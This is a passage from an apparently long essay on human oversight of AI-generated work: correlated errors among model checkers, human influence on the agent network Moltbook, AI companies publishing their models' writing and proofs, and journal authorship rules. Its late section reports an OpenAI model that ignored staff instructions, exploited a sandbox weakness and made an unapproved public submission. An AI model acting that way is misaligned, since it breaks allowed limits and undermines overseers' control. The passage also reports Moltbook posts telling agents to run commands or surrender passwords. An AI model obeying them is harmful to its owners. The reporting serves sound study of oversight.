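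But someone has to read what the checker reports. Litvak's best system produced 512 comments on the ten papers. At two minutes each, a person would need 17 hours to read them, and Litvak didn't measure how many were wrong. *To Err Is Human* (2025) measured this for a different checker. Researchers examined 316 mistakes that the checker reported in 60 published papers and confirmed 263, so about one report in six was a false alarm. In a separate test, the checker found 60% of 90 planted mistakes.

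False alarms make up a larger share of the reports when real faults are rare. Those 60 papers had more than four confirmed mistakes each, whereas only 50 of the 1,000 items are faulty. Suppose a checker catches 30 of the 50 and raises 100 false alarms. A person then has 130 reports to look into, which takes 13 hours at six minutes each. If she judges every report correctly, 20 faulty items get through. If she read all 1,000 items herself, she would spend 100 hours and miss the same number. This is a strong case for using models as checkers, even if they raise many false alarms.

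Adding a second model helps less than adding an independent judge would, because models tend to make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models judge which of two answers was better and checked their judgments against trusted labels. They estimated how many independent judges a group is equivalent to with the formula *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ), where *n* is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Five small models, each prompted in two ways, formed a group of ten judges. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.21, so the ten were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were more accurate, at 91% to 93%, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent judges.

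Suppose two checkers each miss 8% of faults. If their misses are unrelated, about six faults in 1,000 get past both. If their misses have a correlation of 0.56, about 48 do, so the second checker catches fewer than half of the 80 that the first one missed.

Buying the two models from different companies may not help much. Hossain and colleagues found that errors were about as correlated between leading models from different providers as between models from the same one. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) did find more agreement among models from the same developer, but also among more accurate models generally. In Hossain's data, a leading model and a weaker one shared far fewer errors. Adding five small models to six leading ones raised the group's equivalent number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8, but the mixed group's majority vote was still slightly less accurate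 than that of the best three models alone. Using a different kind of software may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with models built specifically to make judgements, and found that they made mistakes in the same places.

Litvak's eleven systems together caught 93 of the 100 errors, which looks more encouraging. But he counted an error as caught if any system reported it, so adding systems could not lower the total, and it would also have added false alarms. The systems also tended to miss the same errors. If their misses had been unrelated, the chance that all eleven missed a given error would have been about one in 6,500, and they would almost certainly have caught all 100. Running the same model three times found no new errors.

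All seven errors that every system missed were omissions. In one paper, Litvak had deleted the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures, and no system flagged its absence. The draft of the pool story had the same kind of error, since it left out Tuesday's vote. A second model is most likely to make the same mistake as the first when something is missing from the text, or when both rely on the same outdated document.

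People and models can also miss the same problems. In Anthropic's test, the classifier let 116 dangerous commands through. The testers refused six of these, but would have refused about 16 if their refusals had been unrelated to the classifier's.

The table compares these arrangements for the same 1,000 items, 50 of which are faulty. The assumptions are six minutes per check, a 60% catch rate for both people and models, and 100 false alarms from each model.

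| What the reviewer reads | Hours | Faulty items published |
|---|---|---|
| A random 20% | 20 | 44 |
| The riskiest 20%, with 60% of the faults | 20 | 32 |
| Everything | 100 | 20 |
| What one model flags | 13 | 20 |
| What either of two models flags, errors correlated at 0.56 | Up to 24 | 15 |
| What either of two models flags, errors unrelated | Up to 24 | 8 |

The real numbers for news could be quite different, because nobody in these studies planted errors in an agent's news stories and measured how many an editor or a second model caught. The same gap exists for code. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) couldn't establish whether AI authors and AI reviewers shared mistakes, because its data didn't show which models were involved or which defects were real. It proposes planting known defects and comparing reviewers that use the same model as the author, a related one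 and an independent one. A publisher could run a small version of that test in a week.

The operator can also have the agents produce fewer items. If Lind's agents wrote thirty stories a day instead of sixty, her two hours would give her four minutes for each, enough to open the main source. He and colleagues recommend that companies set targets for how much people review and how thoroughly, as well as for output, and decide in advance what may be released without human review. A news site would work out how many sensitive stories an editor can check properly in a day and have the agents write no more than that.

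## On social networks built for AI agents, who is writing the posts?

Brown Brothers put invented human names on machine-written articles. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in late January 2026, has the reverse problem, because a person can write a post and pass it off as an agent's. The site resembles Reddit, with communities, votes and threaded comments. People may read it, but only agents are supposed to post.

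Within days, agents on Moltbook seemed to be discussing their own consciousness, founding a lobster-themed religion called Crustafarianism and publishing manifestos against humanity. Elon Musk called it "the very early stages of the singularity", according to *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026). The agents appeared to have chosen these subjects with hardly any human involvement, but people could have written the posts themselves or told their agents what to say.

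### How an agent joins and what it is told

Moltbook's agents run on OpenClaw, an open-source program that stays active on its owner's computer and can start tasks without a new request. Exame's *Quem decide o que a IA publica?* (2026) described how an agent joins. The owner tells it to read a file of instructions from the site. The agent then registers and receives an access key and a link. The owner uses the link to claim the agent by confirming an email address and posting a verification code on X. This shows that somebody controls an email address and an X account, but not who will write the posts, since anyone with the access key can post.

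The instructions also tell the agent to keep coming back. According to *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026), the agent adds Moltbook to its "heartbeat", a list of tasks it repeats on a schedule. At each check-in, it fetches a checklist from Moltbook's server and follows it, reading the feed and perhaps commenting or posting. The interval was about four hours until the site cut it to 30 minutes on 5 February.

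Owners shape what their agents write mainly through a file called SOUL.md, which describes an agent's personality, interests and tone. *When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026) argues that these files let owners determine what an agent believes and which topics it takes up, though some owners probably leave it a lot of freedom. An agent can also rewrite the file if its owner allows that. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) mentions documented cases in which this changed the agent's personality and led to hostile behaviour. After such a rewrite, the owner may no longer know what the agent's instructions are.

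Moltbook itself influences the posts too. Its instruction file suggested topics such as "share something you helped your human with today". Li found that 17.2% of posts used phrases like "my human" before the site shut down temporarily at the start of February. The agents got the phrase from the file, so it is weak evidence of affection or a shared agent culture.

Zerhoudi and colleagues compared 41 archived copies of the site's instruction files and found six changes over 40 days. Around 1 March, the site added a checklist with an instruction not to post just because time had passed, and daily posts fell by 48%. Every sample command in the files posted to a community called "general", which received 63% of all posts. Advice outside the checklist seemed to have much less effect. The files had long included advice to upvote good posts, but few comments got any votes. When upvoting became part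 of the checklist, the share of comments with an upvote rose only from 4.4% to 4.8%.

These comparisons have no control group, Moltbook's population was changing quickly at the time, and the March result rests on four days of data. After the site limited new agents to three posts in their first 24 hours, new agents still averaged 3.57 posts on their first day, so either the limit didn't work on everyone or the "first day" covers a different period. But the use of "general" is hard to explain without the instruction files. Moltbook's staff could influence more than 100,000 agents by editing one file, without needing the owners' approval.

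### What Wiz found in the database

The security company Wiz found that anyone could read and alter Moltbook's database with a key visible in the website's code. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reported that the site had 1.5 million registered agents but only about 17,000 human owners, or 88 agents per owner. Nothing limited how many agents one person could register. People could also post as agents by sending an ordinary web request, and the site had no way to check whether an agent was AI.

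The database contained the agents' access keys, so a stranger could take over any account. Visitors could also edit existing posts, which a Wiz researcher proved by changing one. Wiz contacted Moltbook on the evening of 31 January, and Moltbook finished fixing the flaws about three hours later. Until then, a stranger could have written posts on a real agent's account. The fixes didn't stop owners from posting with their own agents' keys.

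Wiz concluded that the network was "largely humans operating fleets of bots", but Zerhoudi and colleagues inferred that there were no bot farms. They found 106,916 X accounts linked to the agent profiles they had collected by early March, and all but eight of these accounts had a single agent.

Unlike the other count, Wiz's included all registrations, many of which may never have had an owner or posted anything. On 1 October 2026, only 7.3% of Moltbook's registered agents were verified and tied to a human, according to Exame. If the share was similarly low in January, the average of 88 agents per owner is a poor guide to what a typical owner did.

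The claim that there were no bot farms is also too strong, because one person can open many X accounts. In the same data, 71% of the owners' accounts had neither a profile picture nor a biography. Li found that 31% of the first 22,020 agents had names that seemed to come from a batch, including 167 variations on "coalition_node".

### Telling people from agents by their timing

Li, a researcher at Tsinghua University, used the timing of posts to try to tell whether people were intervening. An agent that follows a schedule should post at fairly even intervals. A person is more likely to prompt an agent several times in one evening and then not again for days. Li took regular posting as a sign of an autonomous agent and irregular posting as a sign of human influence.

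The measure is the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the time between an account's posts divided by the mean time between them. Dividing by the mean makes it possible to compare an agent that posts every hour with one that posts every day.

Suppose two agents each publish five posts over 16 hours. The gaps between posts are 3, 5, 3 and 5 hours for the first agent and 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours for the second. Both have a mean gap of 4 hours. Each of the first agent's gaps is 1 hour from the mean, so the standard deviation is 1 and the coefficient of variation is 0.25. The second agent's gaps are 3, 3, 3 and 9 hours from the mean. The squares of these differences average 27, which gives a standard deviation of about 5.2 and a coefficient of about 1.3. Li counts accounts below 0.5 as autonomous, those above 1 as human-influenced, and those in between as unclear.

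Li collected 226,938 posts by 55,932 accounts from the site's first two weeks. Only 9,838 accounts had the five posts needed for a classification, which left out the other 82%. In the version of the paper dated 12 February 2026, Li classified 15.3% of those 9,838 accounts as autonomous, 54.8% as human-influenced and 29.9% as unclear.

### The shutdown as a test

After the security breach, Moltbook closed for about 44 hours and reset every agent's access key, so owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Someone actively prompting an agent would probably notice quickly that it was disconnected, while someone who had left one running might not notice for days. If the timing method works, accounts with irregular timing should have returned first, and Li reported that they did. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9%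 overall.

Li undermines this evidence by arguing the opposite elsewhere in the paper. There, Li reports that the share of autonomous accounts rose from 9.2% before the shutdown to 47.9% in the days after it, and explains that scheduled agents needed no manual reconnection and came back before people did. The two accounts contradict each other on whether those agents needed a new key. If either group returning first counts as support for the method, the shutdown doesn't test it.

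The shutdown may also have distorted the classification. If an agent posts exactly every four hours, but one of its 20 gaps lasts 44 hours because the site was closed, its mean gap is six hours, the standard deviation is about 8.7 hours and the coefficient is 1.45. Li's method would classify this agent as human-influenced despite its regular schedule. Li describes removing only gaps under one second, so gaps caused by the shutdown were apparently included.

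Accounts that posted soon after the restart had probably also posted before the shutdown, which would give them this long gap, while accounts that joined later would not have it. The shutdown itself could therefore explain part of the difference between 87.7% and 36.9%, even if nobody was prompting the agents.

The change in check-in interval on 5 February could cause the same problem. An agent that posted at every check-in might have ten gaps of four hours followed by forty gaps of half an hour. Its coefficient would be 1.17, although it had followed its instructions exactly.

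### Regular people and irregular agents

A person can also post regularly. If Nora Lind wrote a week's posts on Sunday and had software publish one each morning at nine, her coefficient would be close to zero, and Li's method would count her as an autonomous agent. Li acknowledged that people could imitate a schedule but thought doing so would limit their flexibility, which is a small drawback for someone who wants to pass as an agent.

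Agents can post irregularly without any human involvement. Their computers may be off overnight, or they may choose not to post at some check-ins. If an agent has the same chance *p* of posting at every check-in, its coefficient is √(1 − *p*). An agent that posts at half of its check-ins would score 0.71, in the unclear range. It would have to post at more than three-quarters of them to count as autonomous. The method therefore tends to miss autonomous agents that are selective about what they post.

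Even the accounts that Li classified as autonomous don't fit the original schedule well. They published a median of 11.3 posts a day, but an agent that checks in every four hours and posts once each time can publish only six. Some may have switched to the 30-minute interval, and others may have been ordinary scripts with timers.

Zerhoudi and colleagues interpreted irregular timing in almost the opposite way, as a sign of automation. They found that 99 of the 100 most active accounts still posting near the end of their study were irregular. They attributed this to automation because the accounts acted in rapid bursts and then went quiet. Many of the gaps between actions were shorter than a second, which is too short for a person to have been typing.

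The spam campaigns documented by 10a Labs show how both readings can be partly right. On 31 January, an account called Hackerclaw published 4,999 nearly identical posts in one minute. A person almost certainly decided to run the script that did this, so "human-influenced" is a fair description, but nobody wrote the posts one by one. Irregular timing can mean that a person wrote each post, asked an agent for a post now and then, or started a script and left.

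Li had no set of posts of known origin, so Li couldn't calculate how often the method was wrong. A few dozen owners could provide such a set by recording which posts they prompted over two weeks. Two other possible signs of human influence, promotional wording and the type of X account behind an agent, had no clear relationship with timing. Li took this to mean that the signs capture different kinds of influence, but the same result would be expected if timing were a poor measure of influence.

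Li completed the study in under three weeks, used AI tools heavily for the analysis, and warned that errors might remain. I take from it that human involvement was probably common on Moltbook in those two weeks, but I wouldn't rely on the 54.8% figure.

### The posts that made headlines

Li looked for the first post on each of six themes that had attracted attention and found that none came from a clearly autonomous account. The first posts about consciousness, Crustafarianism and cryptocurrency came from irregular accounts, and the first anti-human post came from an account in the unclear range. Li couldn't classify the accounts that started the other two themes, "my human" and a secret language for agents.

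This is weaker evidence than it seems, because only 15.3% of the classified accounts were autonomous. If the four first posts had come from random accounts, there would have been a 51% chance that none was autonomous. The first post to use certain keywords also may not be the one that went viral.

Li's second piece of evidence is that most of the themes became much rarer after the shutdown, with anti-human posts falling from 0.43% to 0.06% of the total. Li concluded that these themes had depended on human effort. But jokes and fashions can also fade on their own. And if people had returned first, as Li argued, one might expect their favourite subjects to return with them.

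Tracing a particular post to its source is more convincing. Li cites Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who traced several viral screenshots to human marketing accounts or found that the posts weren't on Moltbook at all. The Next Web's *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent ‘social network’* reported that people had staged the post in which an agent seemed to rally others to develop a secret language. Li's analysis had left the origin of that theme undecided.

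The conversations were also less social than the headlines suggested. Li found that 93.8% of comments replied to a post instead of to another comment. When one agent commented on another's post, the other reciprocated about 1% of the time, compared with 20% to 30% in typical human networks. In a larger dataset, Zerhoudi and colleagues found a reciprocation rate of 3.3%, and 91.4% of those who started a thread never commented in it.

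Shallow conversation isn't evidence that people wrote the posts. The checklist didn't tell agents to look for replies to their own posts until March, so many agents may never have checked. Li did find that threads started by irregular accounts opened with longer posts than those started by regular accounts, averaging 119 words against 67, and drew more comments. But by the second level of replies, comments in those threads had shrunk to 16 words, against 38 in the other threads. Li concluded that a person's influence on a conversation fades quickly as agents respond to one another. However, only 267 threads reached the second level, and comment length is a crude measure of influence.

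### After Meta bought the site

Meta announced on 10 March 2026 that it was buying Moltbook. Moltbook's founders, Matt Schlicht and Ben Parr, were to join Meta Superintelligence Labs, according to Sobhan's *Meta to acquire Moltbook, social media site for AI agents* (2026). TechRadar's *Meta snaps up AI agent social network Moltbook* noted that the price was undisclosed. In a statement quoted in Ars Technica's *Meta acquires Moltbook, the AI agent social network* (2026), Meta praised the founders' way of "connecting agents through an always-on directory". A directory of agents could be useful to Meta even if people had written many of the early posts.

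The site has remained active. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) analysed more than 4 million posts and 19 million comments from about 185,000 active agents. Exame's analysis of a much smaller sample suggests that posting has become very concentrated. The top ten accounts published 52% of the sampled posts from June to September, compared with 6% for the top ten during the viral phase. The share of posts with terms related to consciousness fell from 5.4% to 1.1%, while the share about building agents rose from 15.7% to 27.6%.

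Moltbook now uses a reverse captcha, a puzzle meant to show that the poster is a machine. 10a Labs pointed out that a person can solve it by hand or have a language model solve it. Even when an agent solves the puzzle, its owner may have supplied the post's text. Other ways of establishing authorship also have problems.

### Directing an agent without supervising it

Suppose Lind sets up a Moltbook agent to discuss local government. She gives it the personality of a cheerful small-town reporter in its SOUL.md file, lets it check in every 30 minutes and goes to bed. She has directed the agent by choosing its personality and subject, but she isn't supervising it unless she reads at least some of its posts and can stop it when something goes wrong. Her description of its personality won't help if it publishes someone's private complaint overnight.

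Someone can also supervise an agent without directing it. If Lind's colleague had no part in writing the file but read every post before publication and could reject it, he would be the supervisor.

Timing doesn't reveal this kind of supervision. If Lind read all her agent's posts each morning and deleted the bad ones, the agent could keep its regular schedule and Li would classify it as autonomous. If she prompted it at irregular times to post about cryptocurrency and never read the results, it would probably count as human-influenced. So even if the method works perfectly, the 54.8% doesn't estimate how many agents had a supervisor.

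10a Labs described Moltbook's agents as "typically configured and overseen by human operators". Its study examined what the agents posted but didn't measure whether their owners read any of it. Neither did Li or Zerhoudi and colleagues.

Many owners seem not to have read their agents' posts closely. The most active account that Zerhoudi and colleagues examined made 58,995 posts and comments in 40 days, an average of more than one a minute. Agents also published access keys and other credentials, which an owner who read the post beforehand would have had good reason to stop. Wiz found that agents had shared keys to OpenAI's services in private messages, and strangers could have used those keys at the owners' expense.

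Malicious posts give owners another reason to watch what their agents read and do. 10a Labs classified about 1.5% of 228,684 posts as malicious, including some with instructions for agents to run commands on their owners' computers or hand over passwords. It didn't test how many agents followed such instructions. An owner who never looks at her agent's activity might not find out if it did, even though she wrote its personality file and it is tied to her X account.

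A simple experiment could show how many owners read their agents' posts. Researchers could give each owner twenty posts from the past week, ten by her agent and ten by agents with similar personalities, and ask her which ones her agent wrote. An owner who had read her agent's posts should do much better than chance, and one who had only written the SOUL.md file probably wouldn't.

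## Do AI companies check what their own models publish?

Many owners on Moltbook seem not to read what their agents post. A company that develops a model is much better placed to check the model's work, because it knows the model's weaknesses, can read its logs and can shut it down. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published writing by their own models. Human involvement ranged from full editing to no decision. Almost everything known about how the companies review this writing comes from the companies themselves.

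### A machine's name on edited work

In 2025 Anthropic ran a blog called "Claude Explains" about technical subjects and ways to use its model Claude. The homepage described a place "where Claude is writing on every topic under the sun". Tom's Guide's *I just read Claude's new blog* remarked that this made Claude sound like an unsupervised blogger. Anthropic said that subject experts and editors improved Claude's drafts, adding practical examples and context, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic's AI is Writing Its Own Blog*.

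Anthropic credited a machine with work that people had partly done, whereas McClatchy put reporters' names on machine-written text. If experts did review every post, the blog's readers were less likely to be misled by errors than readers of a McClatchy rewrite. But they could easily overestimate the model. Someone who admired a post on data analysis might ask Claude for a similar report and use it unedited, without knowing that the post had needed an expert's help. Anthropic sells access to Claude, so it stood to gain if readers overestimated what the model could do alone.

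Without the original drafts, outsiders can't tell whether the editors rewrote half of each post or only added an example. A byline such as "Drafted by Claude, revised by [editor's name]" would have given readers more information than the homepage did, and someone to contact about mistakes.

### Review without editing

Anthropic took nearly the opposite approach with Claude Opus 3, a model it retired on 5 January 2026. The model's answers in an interview about its retirement included a wish to share its "musings, insights, or creative works", and staff suggested a blog. In *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, Anthropic promised weekly essays for at least three months in a newsletter called Claude's Corner. Staff would review each essay and post it by hand, but wouldn't edit it and would have "a high bar for vetoing any content".

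Readers can tell that the author is a machine because the first post opens by introducing Claude as an AI created by Anthropic (PCWorld, 2026). The announcement also explains the review and says that Claude doesn't speak for Anthropic and that Anthropic doesn't necessarily endorse Claude's views.

The reviewers can veto an essay, but Anthropic hasn't said on what grounds. They would presumably veto a false accusation against a named person. An essay about what retirement is like for a language model is harder to review, because there is nothing to compare it with. A record of no vetoes would be as hard to interpret as any other low rejection rate, so it would help if Anthropic published how many essays were vetoed and why.

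Anthropic could also influence the essays without breaking its promise not to edit them. It planned to try different prompts, and to show the model its earlier essays or recent news. If a reviewer disliked an essay, staff could change the prompt and generate another, without editing or formally vetoing anything. The announcement doesn't rule that out. To show how freely the model writes, Anthropic would have to publish the prompts and discarded essays too.

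A newspaper might put a similar disclaimer on a guest column, but a guest columnist can defend the column or apologise for it, while Opus 3 can't publish a correction unless Anthropic posts it. Anthropic chooses the prompts, reviews the essays and controls the account, so it is responsible for factual errors even if it endorses none of the opinions.

### What a formal proof establishes

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model to GitHub, a site for sharing code. That is far more than anyone could review quickly. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they came from an evaluation in which the model attempted about 4,000 problems. OpenAI sorted the manuscripts into 372 families, each with a main result and sometimes alternative proofs or consequences.

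Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reported that about 42% of the main results came with a proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A person or model writing a Lean proof must state the claim and the argument precisely enough for a computer to check them. A small program called the kernel accepts the proof only if every step follows from the definitions and a few basic assumptions, however long or persuasive the argument is. The writer can add other assumptions, but Lean can list which ones a proof uses.

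Someone still has to check that the formal statement means what the paper claims. For example, a paper might claim to prove that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If the Lean file defines "prime" so loosely that every odd number qualifies, the proof is trivial, since any even number is 1 plus an odd number. Lean would accept the proof even though it doesn't establish the paper's claim. To find this mistake, a person has to read the statement and the definitions it relies on, which are usually much shorter than the proof.

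The formal proof can also differ from the written one. On 8 September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about whether the equations for moving fluids always behave well. Its model took 88 hours to find the solution, and formalising and checking it took another 17, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge then found that the formal proof, written in Lean, doesn't match the one in the paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reported that Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, but not the paper's. OpenAI said its models may have found two different proofs. If so, the problem is solved, but a mathematician who builds on the paper's argument is relying on steps that Lean hasn't checked.

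Lean can't check whether a result is new either, because its kernel has no access to the literature. In October 2025 the OpenAI manager Kevin Weil wrote that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The model had found existing solutions in the literature, as The Decoder explained in *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. A later result by OpenAI's model Astra was a new theorem but less original than it first appeared. Scientific American reported that its key step combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019, which a specialist who knew those papers could notice.

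### Why news has no equivalent

The kernel, the program that checks a formal proof, can replace a human reading of the steps because everything that determines whether they are valid is in the file. It also works completely differently from the model that wrote the proof, so the two are unlikely to make the same mistakes, whereas pairs of language models often do.

Nora Lind's checking agent did something comparable when it confirmed that the pool story followed from the committee paper. One could write the story as a theorem: if the paper describes the council's final decision, the pool will close on 1 March. The reasoning is valid, but the assumption is false because the councillors postponed the decision on Tuesday. Mathematicians can use the same agreed assumptions for decades, whereas each news story depends on new facts that somebody has to establish by phoning the town hall or watching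 the meeting.

Software can check some parts of a news story exactly, such as whether votes add up, a percentage follows from two numbers, or a quotation matches a transcript. These checks don't show that the transcript is complete or that the quoted official was telling the truth. Omissions are also hard to detect because, unlike a proof that fails when a step is missing, a news story can read perfectly well with a fact missing.

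### The manuscripts without a formal proof

If each family has one main result, about 216 of the 372 had no Lean proof. Readers have to judge these much as they would any other unreviewed paper. OpenAI warned that some unformalised results could have problems and described the manuscripts as raw research data rather than finished papers, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

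OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of releasing them because of a sign error, as reported in Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others, some to repair proofs and one to update a citation. These 17 are 2.4% of the 722 manuscripts, but this counts only problems found in the first day.

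None of the three withdrawn manuscripts had a Lean proof, according to thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI*. This is only weak evidence that Lean works, because all three withdrawals came from a single mistake. More than half of the results were unformalised, so a random mistake would probably have affected unformalised results anyway.

Reports disagree about who found the error. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* relayed OpenAI's statement that an internal audit had found it, whereas Infobae credited outside experts. If the audit did find it, OpenAI could have run that audit before publication. The file name of one withdrawn manuscript contains the date 18 September, so the company probably had the manuscript for more than two weeks before publishing it.

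OpenAI's confidence in a proof can't safely replace review. In February 2026 it published attempts at ten research problems from the First Proof challenge. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that correctness in such specialised fields is hard to establish without experts. The company thought at least five attempts were likely correct, but experts had already rejected one it had been confident in, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*.

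The number of wrong results in the October release also depends on how OpenAI chose them from the 4,000 attempts. Suppose 300 attempts were correct, the other 3,700 were wrong but looked like proofs, and the selection kept every correct one and 2% of the wrong ones. OpenAI would then publish 374 results, and 74 of them, about one in five, would be wrong. If the model had instead reported failure on most of the 3,700, there would be far fewer errors. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve. Knowing how it failed would help readers judge how much to trust the published results. He expects most of them to be correct or fixable, but thinks some proofs will have errors, possibly serious ones.

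For now, the checking falls to mathematicians who didn't ask for the work. If each of the 216 unformalised results took a specialist a week, one person would need more than four years to check them all. Specialists can share the job, but some find it hard to start. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts connected with his field and considered only seven relevant. Only one was formally verified, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), which suggests that the share of results formally checked is well below 42% in some fields. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University dismissed some of the texts as AI garbage, but Hector Pasten, in Chile, found that the papers he looked at cited other people's work better.

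Alex Townsend of Cornell thinks OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first. That seems right to me. That order would have delayed some true results, but readers could have concentrated on what the verified theorems mean before having to search the other manuscripts for errors.

OpenAI had come closer to this in August, when it published ten results, each with a formal proof, in a 249-page document described in noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026). OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* credited the model with the mathematical arguments and said that claiming human authorship would misrepresent how they came about. The company still took responsibility for the proofs' correctness, which is safer to do when every result has a formal proof.

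Readers could also mistake outside advice for outside review. OpenAI consulted an independent group of mathematicians about how to release the October manuscripts. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* described the breakthroughs as "confirmed" by the group. But Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI* reported that the group said its involvement was not validation. Engadget noted that OpenAI hadn't followed all of the group's advice, since it left out the prompts and the computing time for each problem. OpenAI says nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent, but Sutherland considers this unverified until others can use the model.

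Later that month, OpenAI arranged for experts to review a proof before its release, but announced the result before they had finished. On 26 October it said its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, a framework used in particle physics, has a sound mathematical basis. Hindustan Times reported that five physicists are holding back the 1,147-page proof until they are convinced it is correct. The public cannot see the proof until then, and reading it once at ten pages per working day would take more than five months.

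### A submission nobody approved

People at OpenAI decided to release the manuscripts, but in another case an OpenAI model published something against its instructions. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a model, designed to work alone for long periods, that was taking part in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Staff told it to post its results only on Slack, a workplace messaging service, but it followed the contest's rules, under which results are posted on GitHub. The model was running in a sandbox, an environment meant to block outside access. Earlier models had given up at that point, but this one found a weakness after about an hour and made a public submission.

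Moltbook's agents also act on instructions their owners didn't write, but their owners at least signed them up for the site. OpenAI's staff, by contrast, had told the model not to do what the contest's rules called for.

OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it. Six later record-setting entries cite it, including one by Anthropic's model Opus 4.7, which another company was testing. The failure was that nobody had agreed to publish the method. It evidently worked, so a reviewer looking only for errors might have approved it.

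OpenAI paused internal access to the model after this and other incidents. Its existing controls mostly checked one action at a time, so the model could reach a forbidden result through steps that each looked acceptable. The company added an automated monitor that follows the whole session and checks for signs that the model is bypassing a restriction. The monitor can pause the work and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. OpenAI also trained the model to retain instructions better over long sessions and gave users a clearer view of the model's actions. Passi and Singh found that most developers neglected that view.

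There is little evidence that this works, and it comes from OpenAI. The company replayed a small set of earlier sessions in which the model had misbehaved, and said the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, but it gave no catch rate. It judged all the missed actions to be low severity and acknowledged that a session may go differently when replayed.

OpenAI said in July that it had seen no serious circumvention since restoring access several weeks earlier, but that would not include any it failed to detect. The Hugging Face attack that RuntimeWire covered doesn't necessarily mean the monitor failed, since the agents involved may not have been running under it.

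The user's decision after an alert could also become a formality. In Anthropic's test, only about one person in seven refused a dangerous command. Users will probably pay more attention to an occasional alert that explains what looks wrong than to one of many routine requests, if few alerts are false. OpenAI says it made the first version deliberately cautious and has been reducing unnecessary interruptions. OpenAI could show whether users take the alerts seriously by reporting how often users let the model continue and how often that was a mistake.

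## How do journals and software projects hold people responsible for machine-written work?

OpenAI could set its own rules for releasing 722 manuscripts because it posted them to GitHub. A researcher who submits a paper to a journal, or a programmer who sends a change to the Linux kernel, has to follow the rules of that journal or project. Both fields have long required a named person to take responsibility for the work.

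### Why a model can't be an author

The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) publishes the best-known rules on who counts as an author. Its *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors* sets four conditions. Authors must have contributed substantially to the study's design, data or analysis, and have drafted the paper or reviewed it critically. They must also approve the final version and agree to be accountable for all of the work. This includes making sure that any questions about its accuracy are investigated and resolved.

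A model can meet the first two conditions, but ICMJE excludes it because it can't be responsible for the work. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals, takes the same position. COPE (2023) added that a tool is not a legal entity, so it can't declare a conflict of interest or manage copyright.

Even if a model can answer questions about a paper, somebody has to keep the model running, decide whether its answers are good enough and retract the paper if they aren't.

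The human authors therefore have to vouch for everything, including the parts they didn't write. ICMJE tells them to review and edit AI output carefully and to be able to say that it contains no plagiarism. They must also disclose how they used AI, in the acknowledgements if it helped with the writing and in the methods if it collected or analysed data. ICMJE (2026) added a section on AI to its guidance in January.

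These rules work better for researchers who use chatbots than for those who use agents. Suppose an agent chooses the question, runs the analysis and writes the paper, and a researcher reads and approves it. The agent fails the fourth condition, but the researcher arguably fails the first, because she contributed little to the design or the analysis. ICMJE says general supervision alone doesn't make someone an author. On a strict reading, the paper has no eligible author, even if she checked it carefully.

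In practice she would probably claim a share of the design, and the journal would be unlikely to question it. ICMJE lets authors decide who qualifies as an author and says editors shouldn't arbitrate.

The developers of one research agent avoided the problem by doing more of the work themselves. *The Agentic Scientist* (2026) describes how they used it to automate parts of a study on training neural networks. After people thoroughly verified and edited the manuscript, the developers submitted it to the ALIFE 2026 conference, which accepted it after outside peer review. They call the agent a tool and take responsibility for the paper's methods and claims.

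### A conference that required AI first authors

Agents4Science, an online conference held in October 2025, reversed the usual rule by requiring every paper to have an AI as first author. The AI also had to do a substantial part of the planning, research and writing. People could be co-authors. The organisers described the results in *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025).

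The organisers received 315 submissions and rejected 62 as incomplete. Three models (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4) then scored each of the remaining 253 from 1 to 6. A human expert, who couldn't see the models' reviews, read the 79 papers that averaged at least 4, and the organisers accepted 48. No human expert reviewed the other 174.

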